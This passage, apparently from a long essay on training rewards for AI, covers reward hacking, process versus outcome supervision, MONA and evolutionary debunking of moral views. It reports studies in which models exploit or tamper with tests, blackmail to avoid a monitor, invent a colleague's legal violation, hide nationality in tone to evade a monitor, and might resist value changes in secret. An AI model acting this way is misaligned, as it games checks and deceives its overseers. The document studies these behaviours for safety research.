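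Even so, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the change, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and his colleagues add that counting reverts doesn't detect slower problems, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

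Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the later stages with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The combined effects of code completion and two generations of coding agents were as follows:

| What they counted | Change after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
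| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes proposed for merging | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

They also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users.

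Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and decide what to release. The new apps may also be worse, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study shows that a measurement early in the chain can grow enormously while later ones barely change, but it doesn't compare ways of training a model, so it can't show that rewarding tests caused the gap.

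### When the check rewards the wrong thing

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A model graded against an answer key can present a guess as a deduction, and one graded by a test suite can write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. Wang and colleagues also describe agents that tamper with the tests or the logs.

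Under the group comparison, such tricks get their greatest advantage on problems the model can't solve, so they are likely to spread there. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts at such a problem, 15 honest ones fail and one passes by exploiting a gap in the tests. The exploit gets an advantage of 3.87, so training strongly reinforces it. On an easier problem, where 12 of the 15 honest attempts also pass, the exploit gets 0.48, the same as each honest success. Wen's reading task, with its missing stories, had a similar weakness.

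Wang and colleagues explain reward hacking as a result of compression. Developers care about many qualities of an answer, but the reward is a single number, so very different answers can get the same score. Training then finds whichever is easiest to produce. This explanation fits the cases above and resembles Lang and colleagues' account of different runs that leave the same log. But Wang and colleagues go too far in calling reward hacking inevitable. If the aim is to prove a theorem whose statement the developer has fixed, a sound proof checker leaves nothing to exploit. It is much harder to design a reward that captures everything developers care about in software, where code also has to be secure and easy to change.

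### How cheating on tests affects other behavior

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit coding tests also started to misbehave in ways unrelated to code, such as sabotaging AI safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced this result.

Jose and Stastny altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that a correct program would fail, and the practical way to pass was to exploit the tests. They included hints about how to do this in the instructions. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model using the same algorithm as DeepSeek. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to exploit the tests did so almost every time.

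The researchers then put the models through three evaluations:

- An AI auditor held conversations designed to bring out various kinds of misconduct, and a judge scored them.
- In an office scenario, the model had an opportunity to use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would monitor it.
- As a trading assistant, the model could invent a legal violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role.

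Misconduct rose along with cheating during training, but not in runs that never learned to exploit the tests. This resembles the drop in fertility among cattle selected for milk.

One simple remedy was to tell the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but its misconduct scores afterwards were about as low as those of models that had never learned to. A plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing that people who cheat tend to behave badly in other ways too. Exploiting a test with permission isn't cheating, so learning to do it wouldn't lead to other bad behavior.

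The other remedy failed. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, on the grounds that it helps developers find weaknesses. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after training on the exploitable problems, it misbehaved more than the models that hadn't seen the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over the five runs without documents or permission. If the documents had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of all four scores being higher than the other five.

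The second remedy would have looked like a success to anyone who judged it by the model's stated opinions. The researchers saw the failure only when they trained the model further and watched what it did. Approval selection has the same weakness when raters judge a model by what it writes about its values.

These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Real training problems seldom come with wrong tests and hints about how to beat them, and AI graders judged the misconduct in made-up scenarios. The first remedy, permission, may also be unreliable, since Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which it made no measurable difference.

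### Is this selection by consequences?

The case for using tests and proof checkers as rewards is that a model can't pass a working check by being persuasive. A test suite runs the program and compares its output with the expected output. Tangled code made student programmers give up in Wen's experiment, but tangling the code wouldn't help it pass the tests. Since the tests don't depend on what raters believe, a model can also find solutions that no rater would have thought of.

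The case for saying no is that somebody designed the check. Natural selection has no examiner, and it doesn't stop when a wolf passes a test. A training episode usually ends when the tests do, before any user has relied on the program or another programmer has had to change it. The setting is also often artificial. Jose and Stastny could reward exploits over correct programs because they controlled everything in theirs. On this view, verifiable rewards are most like a dairy farmer's milk records, since a person chose what to measure and anything left out can get worse.

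Measuring early isn't always a weakness, though. Lean reads only the text of a proof, before the proof has had any effect on anyone, and yet its verdict is more reliable than most real outcomes. Whether a proof is valid depends entirely on the text, so waiting would add nothing. Whether advice about painkillers is good depends on what happens to the patient. What matters is how much of the aim the check can settle, and this varies by task:

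| Task | What the check settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem that someone else has stated | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the theorem is interesting |
| Make a program faster | How long it takes on the test machine | Whether its output is still right in untested cases |
| Solve a contest problem | Whether the final answer is right | Whether the reasoning is sound |
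| Fix a bug in a large project | Whether the tested cases work | Security, upkeep and usefulness |
| Write an essay or give advice | Very little, such as length or format | Almost everything |

For the first two tasks, "yes" is nearly right, because the check measures most of what the developer wants and the model can't pass it with persuasive wording. For contest problems, "yes" holds if only the answer matters. For work on large projects, "no" is the better answer, because so much depends on what happens after the tests pass.

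Essays and advice can rarely be scored with a verifiable reward. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a dependable reward for writing is hard to construct. For such tasks, DeepSeek trained the model on examples from human annotators and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

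## Approving steps or rewarding results

Some AI safety researchers think training an AI on results is more dangerous than training it on people's judgment of its work. An AI rewarded only for results may get them by a method that nobody understands, or that people would have forbidden if they had seen it.

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the AI research organization Ought, gives two reasons for supervising the process instead. First, results often arrive too late. Nobody can train a system on the 30-year effects of a policy, so training on results mostly improves skills with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. Second, developers have to measure results, and their measures don't fully separate what seems good from what is good. Ought expects that a capable system will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that raises the measure more easily than doing its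 job would.

Ought therefore makes the same complaint about results that others make about ratings. It proposes trusting work because each part makes sense. For example, engineers had never launched a thousand similar telescopes, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold properly because they understood its parts and the plan.

### One task, two designs

Suppose an AI agent has to advise someone on whether to take iron supplements, a task adapted from Ought's essay. The agent asks what the person hopes to gain, searches for studies, discards the unsuitable ones and turns the rest into advice. A developer could train it in either of these ways:

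| | Process supervision | Outcome supervision |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | Each step, such as the decision to discard a study | The result, such as how tired the person feels three months later |
| When | Right after the step | After everything is finished |
| What training reinforces | Steps a reviewer finds sound, even if the person stays tired | Whatever came before a good result, including hiding unfavorable studies if that made the person feel more hopeful |

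Ought expects most systems to fall between approving steps and rewarding results. An AI business adviser could learn from decisions that a human supervisor approved in advance, then use predicted long-term returns to choose between options that look equally good. Ought also expects strong pressure toward outcome supervision, because tuning all the parts of a system together nearly always improves its overall score, although people can then no longer tell what each part does.

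### Early comparisons in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school problems. One model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, and another learned only from whether its final answers were right. They got similar shares of the answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%, but 11.4% of the first model's correct answers and 19.8% of the second's were reached through faulty steps. These last two figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed about what counted as a fault.

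In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model trained on answers worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favorable case for outcome supervision, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains, bad behavior can improve the result, as when an agent manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

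*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model to estimate the chance that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these chances, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each would score 0.60. When this reward model picked from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it chose a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent science and math exams, with 100 solutions per question, it chose a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

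However, Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't train the model that wrote the solutions to score well on it, which would have been a much harder test of the reward model. In an early phase of their labeling, solutions that grew one accepted step at a time also often got stuck in steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress".

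### What replaced step labels

Early in its work on R1, DeepSeek tried reward models that score each step, then abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, that the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and that a learned judge of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". DeepSeek rewarded checked answers instead. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness was hard to determine. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) returned to proofs and instructed the model to argue rigorously and evaluate its own mistakes honestly.

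Step scores are easy to exploit if training adds them up, because a model can then raise its total by adding correct but unnecessary steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) identifies this summing of scores as the main cause of reward hacking and proposes using the lowest step score instead, so that extra steps don't increase the reward. Cheng, Li and colleagues report on the paper's project page that accuracy was 49.3% after training on step scores alone, 48.3% with checked answers alone and 53.3% with both. Checking answers for a tenth of the training was enough to keep the hacking under control.

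So checked answers have largely replaced step labels where an answer key exists, and step scores are most useful as a supplement. But there is some evidence for Ought's worry about rewarding results. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from checked results, exploited loopholes 13.9% of the time. A related model trained mainly on examples did so 0.6% of the time, though the two also differ in other ways.

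### How MONA works

Scoring each step doesn't by itself stop an agent from learning a bad plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards that come after it, so a step that sets up a later trick still gets reinforced. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. Training works like this:

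1. The agent takes one step.
2. An overseer, meaning whoever supplies the reward, scores the step and forecasts how much it will help with the rest of the task. The overseer doesn't wait to see what happens.
3. The training algorithm reinforces the step according to that score alone.
4. The agent takes its next step, which gets its own score. Nothing that happens later changes the score of an earlier step.

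In symbols, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $t$ to maximize the expected value of

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximizes only

$$r_t^I + r_t^A$$

where $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^A$ is the overseer's forecast of the step's later value. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer could see the point of each step.

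Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward for passing those tests. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but forgets to check whether they cover the whole problem. The overseer therefore gives broad tests and trivial tests the same score of 0.9. The agent's programs pass 60% of the broad tests and all of the trivial ones.

With $\gamma = 1$, ordinary reinforcement learning gives broad tests a total of $0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5$ and trivial tests $0.9 + 1 = 1.9$, so it reinforces trivial tests. Under MONA, both get 0.9, so the agent has no reason to switch to trivial tests. If the overseer likes broad tests even slightly better, the agent will learn to write those, without the overseer having to notice the trick.

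### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues ran this coding task with a small Gemini model. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting rather artificial.

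In the second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA agent decided about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form didn't affect its decisions.

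During this experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information in its tone. The agent was still exploiting nationality across two steps, but avoiding a penalty can't explain why it did so covertly. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

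The third environment is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with a box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original project's data that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, and MONA with 0%. The MONA agent did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

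That result used a perfect overseer. When Heath instead trained a model as the overseer, the best version still produced no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training. The experiment doesn't show whether a realistic overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

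MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognize as good. Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, at first looked like a blunder to experts. An overseer who agreed with them would have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise developers to monitor for reward hacking first.

They also warn about using such a monitor as a training signal, which they compare to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic that kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. Training against a weak monitor likewise removes only the misconduct the monitor can detect.

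### Back to judging by appearance

One objection to MONA is that it applies approval selection to every step. Farquhar and colleagues openly want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it causes. The overseer can wrongly predict a plan's effects, just as a rater can misjudge the headache replies. MONA doesn't help when a single answer is misleading, so it doesn't prevent sycophancy.

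The agent can also influence the forecast. MONA removes the agent's incentive to set up tricks for later, but the agent can still gain by making the current step look better than it is. An overseer who asks the agent to explain itself gets more information, but also gives the agent another chance to be persuasive.

Showing the overseer what actually happened seems to solve this problem for shopping advice, but a similar approach failed in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten application. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the application's tone because doing so led to better results.

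Expert forecasts can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well each loan decision would turn out, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

Hindsight feedback therefore helps when a single answer misleads a rater, but it can bring back bad multi-step plans. Farquhar and colleagues would keep foresight feedback for very capable future systems and look for other ways to stop single misleading answers. Their approach seems reasonable for an agent that runs a company's computers for weeks. Hindsight feedback is probably better for a chatbot that answers one question about televisions, because it has little room for a long plan.

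### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. An AI judge typically checks the criteria one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a verifiable reward as the simplest rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check.

A rubric for the headache question might give 5 points for warning that the pills may be part of the cause, 3 for advising a doctor's visit and 2 for being clear and polite. Even a judge who knew nothing about headaches would give the reply that says to carry on only 2 points out of 10, because the person who wrote the rubric knew about them. The writer also had time to look things up and hadn't yet seen a persuasive answer.

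Rubrics fall between approving an answer on sight and measuring its results. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports an experiment that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either signal alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning behind correct answers, which would catch the "2 days in a day" mistake.

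But a rubric describes what somebody expects a good answer to look like. A model could earn the 5 points with a brief warning that most readers would miss. A bad criterion, like the one in Claude's scoring guide for "social harmony", also causes consistent harm.

### Rewarding luck

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases.

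Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, a large effect. Even participants who said outcomes shouldn't count rated the successful decision 0.64 standard deviations higher.

Luck matters less in training than in judging one surgeon, since it tends to cancel out over many cases, but rare disasters are the exception. Suppose an agent saves time by skipping backups and loses important data in one job out of 200. There is a 61% chance that nothing goes wrong in 100 jobs ($0.995^{100}$), and training on those results would reinforce skipping backups, whereas a competent reviewer would object the first time the agent skipped one.

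Baron and Hershey also explain when it is fair to judge a decision by its result. If the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't, a bad result is evidence of a bad decision, especially if the decision maker has a reason to mislead the judge. An AI agent that hides error messages fits this description well, and a judge who ignored its results would lose some of the best evidence available.

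### When each design is safer

Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding results when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and supervising the process otherwise. For safety, rewarding results also requires that the agent be unable to tamper with the measure and that failures do little enough harm that the developer can accept many of them. Proving a fixed theorem meets all these conditions, but running a hospital's computer systems doesn't, because a single failure could kill someone.

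Approving steps is safer for the hospital if the overseer understands them. Each step must be small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, which could mean very small steps for a very capable agent. If nobody can judge the steps and the agent can corrupt the measure of success, neither approving steps nor rewarding results is safe. Ought proposes breaking such work into parts that people can judge, but acknowledges that in computer vision and language processing, systems built from separate parts did much worse than systems trained as a whole.

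Developers can also use results to choose overseers instead of rewarding the agent directly. They could compare each overseer's forecasts with what later happened and keep the most accurate overseers. This would remove a headache adviser who had never heard of medication overuse. But it wouldn't be completely safe, because an overseer could forecast accurately by recognizing which tricks raise the measured result, as the traders might in the loan example. The developer would still have to ask why the overseers expected each step to work.

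## What the difference means for the standing of an AI's moral views

An overseer's forecast can be accurate for a bad reason, so a developer has to ask what it was based on. Evolutionary debunking arguments raise the similar question of whether, given how people came to hold their moral beliefs, there is any reason to think those beliefs are true. Two versions from 2006 have shaped much of the later debate, and both apply, with some changes, to an AI whose moral views came from training.

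### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, whatever anybody thinks of them. The argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced which value judgments people make.
2. A realist must either deny or accept that this influence has some relation to the independent truth about value.
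3. If it has none, most of people's value judgments are probably wrong.
4. If it has one, natural selection must have favored ancestors who could perceive the truth about value, and that is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism can't account for where our values came from.

The case for the opening premise is that some values would be disastrous to hold. Creatures that saw kinship as a reason to attack would kill their own young and leave no descendants. Street thinks natural selection shaped simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that these influenced people's considered opinions, though genes don't fix those opinions.

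If natural selection had no relation to the truth about value, relying on it would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You would get there only by luck. Street argues that people could not solve this problem by thinking, because they can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, and if natural selection distorted all of them, it distorted the ones they test with.

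The widespread belief that one should return favors illustrates why the realist's other option fails. A realist could say that the belief is true and that our ancestors benefited from recognizing its truth. Street thinks it spread because it made people return favors, which benefited them whether or not the belief was true. Her explanation needs fewer assumptions and also covers tendencies that many people now consider mistaken, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist can't explain those tendencies by appealing to moral truth.

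Street finds it far-fetched that most of our values are wrong, so she rejects realism instead. If what is valuable ultimately depends on what people value, then natural selection's influence on their values is no reason to think those values are wrong.

### Joyce's argument

Richard Joyce argues directly that moral beliefs are unjustified. Harvard University's *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, sets out an earlier version of the argument in five steps:

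1. We evolved to make moral judgments because making them helped our ancestors reproduce.
2. It would have helped them even if the judgments were not true.
3. So natural selection would have led us to make these judgments even if they had been untrue.
4. So we evolved to make them irrespective of their truth.
5. So they are unjustified.

Without the second step, the argument would count equally against arithmetic, which presumably helped our ancestors too. But arithmetic helped because it was right. Someone who saw three lions enter a cave and two come out was better off believing that one was still inside.

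Joyce's 2006 book compares moral beliefs to beliefs caused by a pill, as in the baobab tree example. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* discusses a variant in which the pill makes you form some beliefs about Napoleon, and random events determine which ones. Joyce needs this variant because he thinks natural selection gave people the capacity for moral judgment, while upbringing and surroundings supply many of the particular judgments.

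Sinclair objects that those surroundings may include whatever makes a moral judgment true. Suppose you judge an act of torture wrong partly because it causes agony. If the agony is what makes it wrong, you are responding to its wrongness, even though your judgment can be explained without mentioning wrongness.

The evolutionary history is also uncertain. Street presents it as informed speculation, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about Street's and Joyce's accounts.

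### Vavova's reply

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova distinguishes two principles a debunker might rely on. One is that you must give up a belief unless you have good reason, independent of the belief itself, to think it true. The other is that you must give it up if you have good reason to think it mistaken.

The stricter principle would undermine far more than our moral beliefs. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them, so under this principle nobody could trust them or the evidence for evolution that depends on them. Debunkers therefore have to show that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken, which means showing that the beliefs that helped our ancestors differ from the true ones. They can't do this without some idea of which moral beliefs are true, and they have no such idea if they set aside every moral belief. If they keep even a few, such as that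 pain is bad and survival is good, then natural selection seems to have pushed people in roughly the right direction.

Vavova concludes that debunking arguments work better against narrower targets. For example, studies have found that people prefer job applicants with stereotypically white names to those with stereotypically Black names, even when their CVs are otherwise identical. Employers who learn this have good reason to distrust their own rankings, because they can still rely on their belief that race is irrelevant to the job.

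Koon (2021) replies in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* that one can debunk a belief without knowing anything about its subject. For example, a physicist hands Pete a clicking box and tells him it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then learns that the manufacturer built the box as a metronome and threw it out because it couldn't keep time. He should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he has no idea what these fields are. Things made for one job are rarely good at an unrelated one, and Koon applies this to a moral sense that evolved to promote cooperation.

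One might answer that morality and cooperation are closely related. Koon replies that our only grounds for believing this come from our moral sense, and that we can't use a faculty to establish its own reliability when that reliability is in doubt. Koon considers this rule the least secure part of the argument because some philosophers reject it.

### Why an AI is an easier target

Street, Joyce and Vavova wrote about people, so applying their arguments to AI training is a further inference. In some ways the debunker's case is easier to make for AI, because a developer can look up which answers raters preferred and which rewards a model received, while nobody has such records of how human morality evolved.

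People can also question whether to trust an AI's moral views without setting aside their own. They can see that what pleases a reader sometimes differs from what is right, for instance when someone in a quarrel asks who was at fault. Vavova's objection to debunking all of morality therefore doesn't apply to doubts about an AI's moral views. A model that changes its moral advice to suit the user's profile is much like the employer who ranks identical CVs differently.

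Philosophers may doubt that a language model has beliefs at all, but we can still ask whether its statements are evidence. If $S$ means that the model makes a certain claim, then

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid S)}{P(\text{false} \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid \text{true})}{P(S \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

The first fraction on the right is how likely the model is to make the claim if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is to make the claim if the claim is false. If the fraction equals 1, hearing the model make the claim shouldn't change anyone's mind. Before training on approval, the shopping assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say a product had a feature when it did as when it didn't. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely.

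Many philosophers think that basic moral truths, such as that cruelty is wrong, could not have been different. For moral claims, these probabilities should therefore express only a listener's uncertainty about what is right.

### Nine cases

Street points out that natural selection favored creatures that form true beliefs about fires and predators, since a creature that fails to notice them may die. Most animals gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, so natural selection did not favor that ability. An independent moral truth also can't physically harm a creature that fails to notice it.

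The table gives verdicts on whether each process tracks the truth about three kinds of claim. These verdicts are inferences from the arguments above and from the training experiments, not published findings.

| Claim | Natural selection | Approval selection | Outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the rater can check: "That is a snake" | Yes, because mistakes can kill | Yes, if the rater looks | Yes, if mistakes lower the reward |
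| A fact the rater can't check: "Daily ibuprofen can cause headaches" | Not directly | Weakly, since it favors what sounds right | Yes, if the measured result depends on it |
| A moral claim: "Doctors shouldn't lie to patients for their own good" | Disputed, with no clear link | Only as well as the raters' own judgment does | No, beyond what the choice of reward already assumes |

A realist could say that people discovered moral truths by observing and reasoning, general abilities that natural selection favored. Doctors discovered the effects of ibuprofen the same way, even though natural selection didn't track those effects because nobody's ancestors took it. But doctors can check their reasoning by seeing whether patients who stop taking the pills get better. Koon makes a similar point about reading, which is too recent for natural selection to have shaped it much. You can confirm that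 you read correctly by writing a message and asking a friend what it says. Moral reasoning has no obvious check of this kind, which is why the verdict on it is "disputed".

Selecting for approval is weakly connected to facts the rater can't check, because an informed guess is better than nothing. But raters accepted more wrong answers after Wen's models were trained for approval, so this connection can weaken as training continues.

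Its conclusion about moral claims is more open to challenge. If evolution distorted the raters' moral judgment, an AI that learns from them inherits the distortion, so approval alone gives the AI's moral views no better foundation than the raters' own. But that doesn't make the AI's views worthless unless human moral views are worthless too.

### What outcome rewards leave out

Consider again the chatbot that persuades headache patients to cut down on ibuprofen by promising that it won't hurt. Suppose these patients have 15 headache days a month, and those who follow the advice have only 5 by the third month. An honest chatbot warns them about the bad first week, and 60% follow its advice. The dishonest one persuades 70%. The average number of headache days in the third month is then

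$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 15 = 9 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 15 = 8$$

If the reward is fewer headache days, training favors the dishonest chatbot. The reward depends on the medical facts. If cutting down didn't help, patients of both chatbots would still have 15 headache days, and the advice would earn nothing. But the reward doesn't depend on whether lying to patients is wrong, because the averages would be 9 and 8 headache days either way.

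Outcome rewards can therefore make an AI more reliable about facts while giving it no information about right and wrong. They may bring its values closer to the situation Street describes. A willingness to lie for a good cause would spread through training because it leads to rewarded behavior, much as returning favors spread among our ancestors. This is an inference from what the reward measures, not an experimental result. Such rewards can still change an AI's values, since models that learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved elsewhere.

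Silver and Sutton hope that rewards from the world will free AI from the mistakes of its time, as experiments freed physics. Suppose someone in 1800 had trained an AI to run a plantation and rewarded it for the harvest. It might have learned things about soil and cotton that no planter knew, but it wouldn't have learned from any harvest that slavery was wrong. It wouldn't have learned this from the planters' approval either, though it could have from the ratings of an enslaved person.

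Approval selection at least includes someone who can object to a lie, but only if they recognize it. A rater who reads "this won't hurt" and doesn't know it is false has no reason to object. The rater's principles may be fine, but the rater can apply them only to what seems to be happening.

Hindsight feedback still relies on the rater's judgment, but it also shows the rater the results. If the rater sees that the patient had a terrible first week after being promised a painless one, they can recognize the lie and mark it down, even though the patient ended up healthier. Suppose a sound moral verdict requires both the right facts and the right values, and raters have the right values in 80% of cases. If hindsight raises the share of cases in which they have the right facts from 60% to 95%, and having the right facts is independent of having the right values, the share of sound verdicts rises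 from 48% to 76%. It can't exceed 80%, because seeing the results doesn't correct the raters' values.

The question the developer asks raters also matters. Raters who report only how satisfied they are with the result may forgive the lie because it worked, since people tend to judge decisions too kindly when they turn out well.

### Beliefs that serve to please a group

Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, describes a human parallel to approval selection. Creedal beliefs are the moral, political, religious or ideological beliefs that hold a community together. Joshi argues that people are likely to adopt such beliefs regardless of the evidence if three conditions hold:

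- Being wrong costs the individual almost nothing.
- Other people watch what the individual believes, and reward or punish it.
- The evidence is complicated enough that nobody can easily settle the question.

One of the examples is Susan, who thinks human-caused climate change isn't real. Society may suffer badly if many people share her mistake, but her own vote will almost certainly not change any policy. If her friends and colleagues are skeptics too, disagreeing with them could harm her a great deal. She can seem sincere most easily by actually agreeing with them, so she comes to believe what they believe and thinks the evidence led her there. Joshi concludes that such beliefs were never justified, and that people who notice the three conditions in their own case should become less confident.

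This argument avoids the problem Vavova raises because it gives a specific reason to expect mistakes and doesn't cast doubt on most beliefs. For example, if you are wrong about which antibiotic to take, you are the one who suffers, so you have good reason to get it right.

The three conditions also fit the moral statements of a model trained on approval. Its score doesn't change if its advice later ruins a friendship, raters judge what it says, and moral questions are hard to settle. The comparison is imperfect because Susan convinces herself, whereas a model may say things its internal estimates contradict. The remedy still carries over fairly well. Joshi advises people to work out whose approval they depend on and which opinions those people would punish. A developer could similarly train copies of a model with raters from different communities and see which moral statements change. Those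 that stay the same might still be wrong, but they would be less likely to reflect one group's tastes.

When training rewards outcomes, there may be nobody for the AI to please. In that case Joshi's argument no longer applies, but Street's does, because training keeps whatever attitudes lead to rewarded behavior.

### An AI that debunks its own values

Dale and Saad consider what happens if a capable AI comes across a debunking argument and changes its values in response. They think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much. Responding correctly to such arguments wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe, but responding badly could make a safe one dangerous. They find that four common training methods don't solve the problem by themselves:

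- In imitation learning, an AI copies what people do. Experts disagree about debunking arguments, so there is no agreed response to copy.
- In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI works out people's values from their behavior. Even if it gets them right, it might abandon them when it meets a debunking argument.
- In RLHF, the feedback would have to cover debunking arguments specifically, because most adults have no training in judging them. Good data would be hard to find.
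- In iterated amplification, copies of a model split up a hard task, and the developer trains a new model on their combined work. This might suit a long proof, but the questions that debunking arguments raise about ethics, knowledge and science are hard to separate.

In each case, Dale and Saad suggest adding a way for people to correct the AI, for example by training it to ask for approval before any high-stakes action. They warn that an AI may resist having its values changed, and that punishing visible resistance could teach it to resist in secret.

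Dale and Saad also propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only if most or all of them agree. An argument that misleads one member might not mislead the others. As a test, they suggest giving three versions of GPT-4 different moral theories and having them vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget. If the vote must be unanimous, the parliament passes the test when at least one member votes no. But versions of one model may miss the same problems, as AI judges from different companies did when they praised a business plan that Chinese law prohibited. Dale and Saad do also suggest using different designs and training data.

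Their worry seems more serious for an AI trained on outcomes, though they don't discuss this. An AI that learned its values from people's moral judgments can reply to a debunker that those people may have been right, but an AI that came to tolerate lying because lying raised its reward can't. Giving up its tolerance of lying might be an improvement, but the same reasoning could lead it to discard good values it acquired in the same way.

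### Moral mistakes with visible costs

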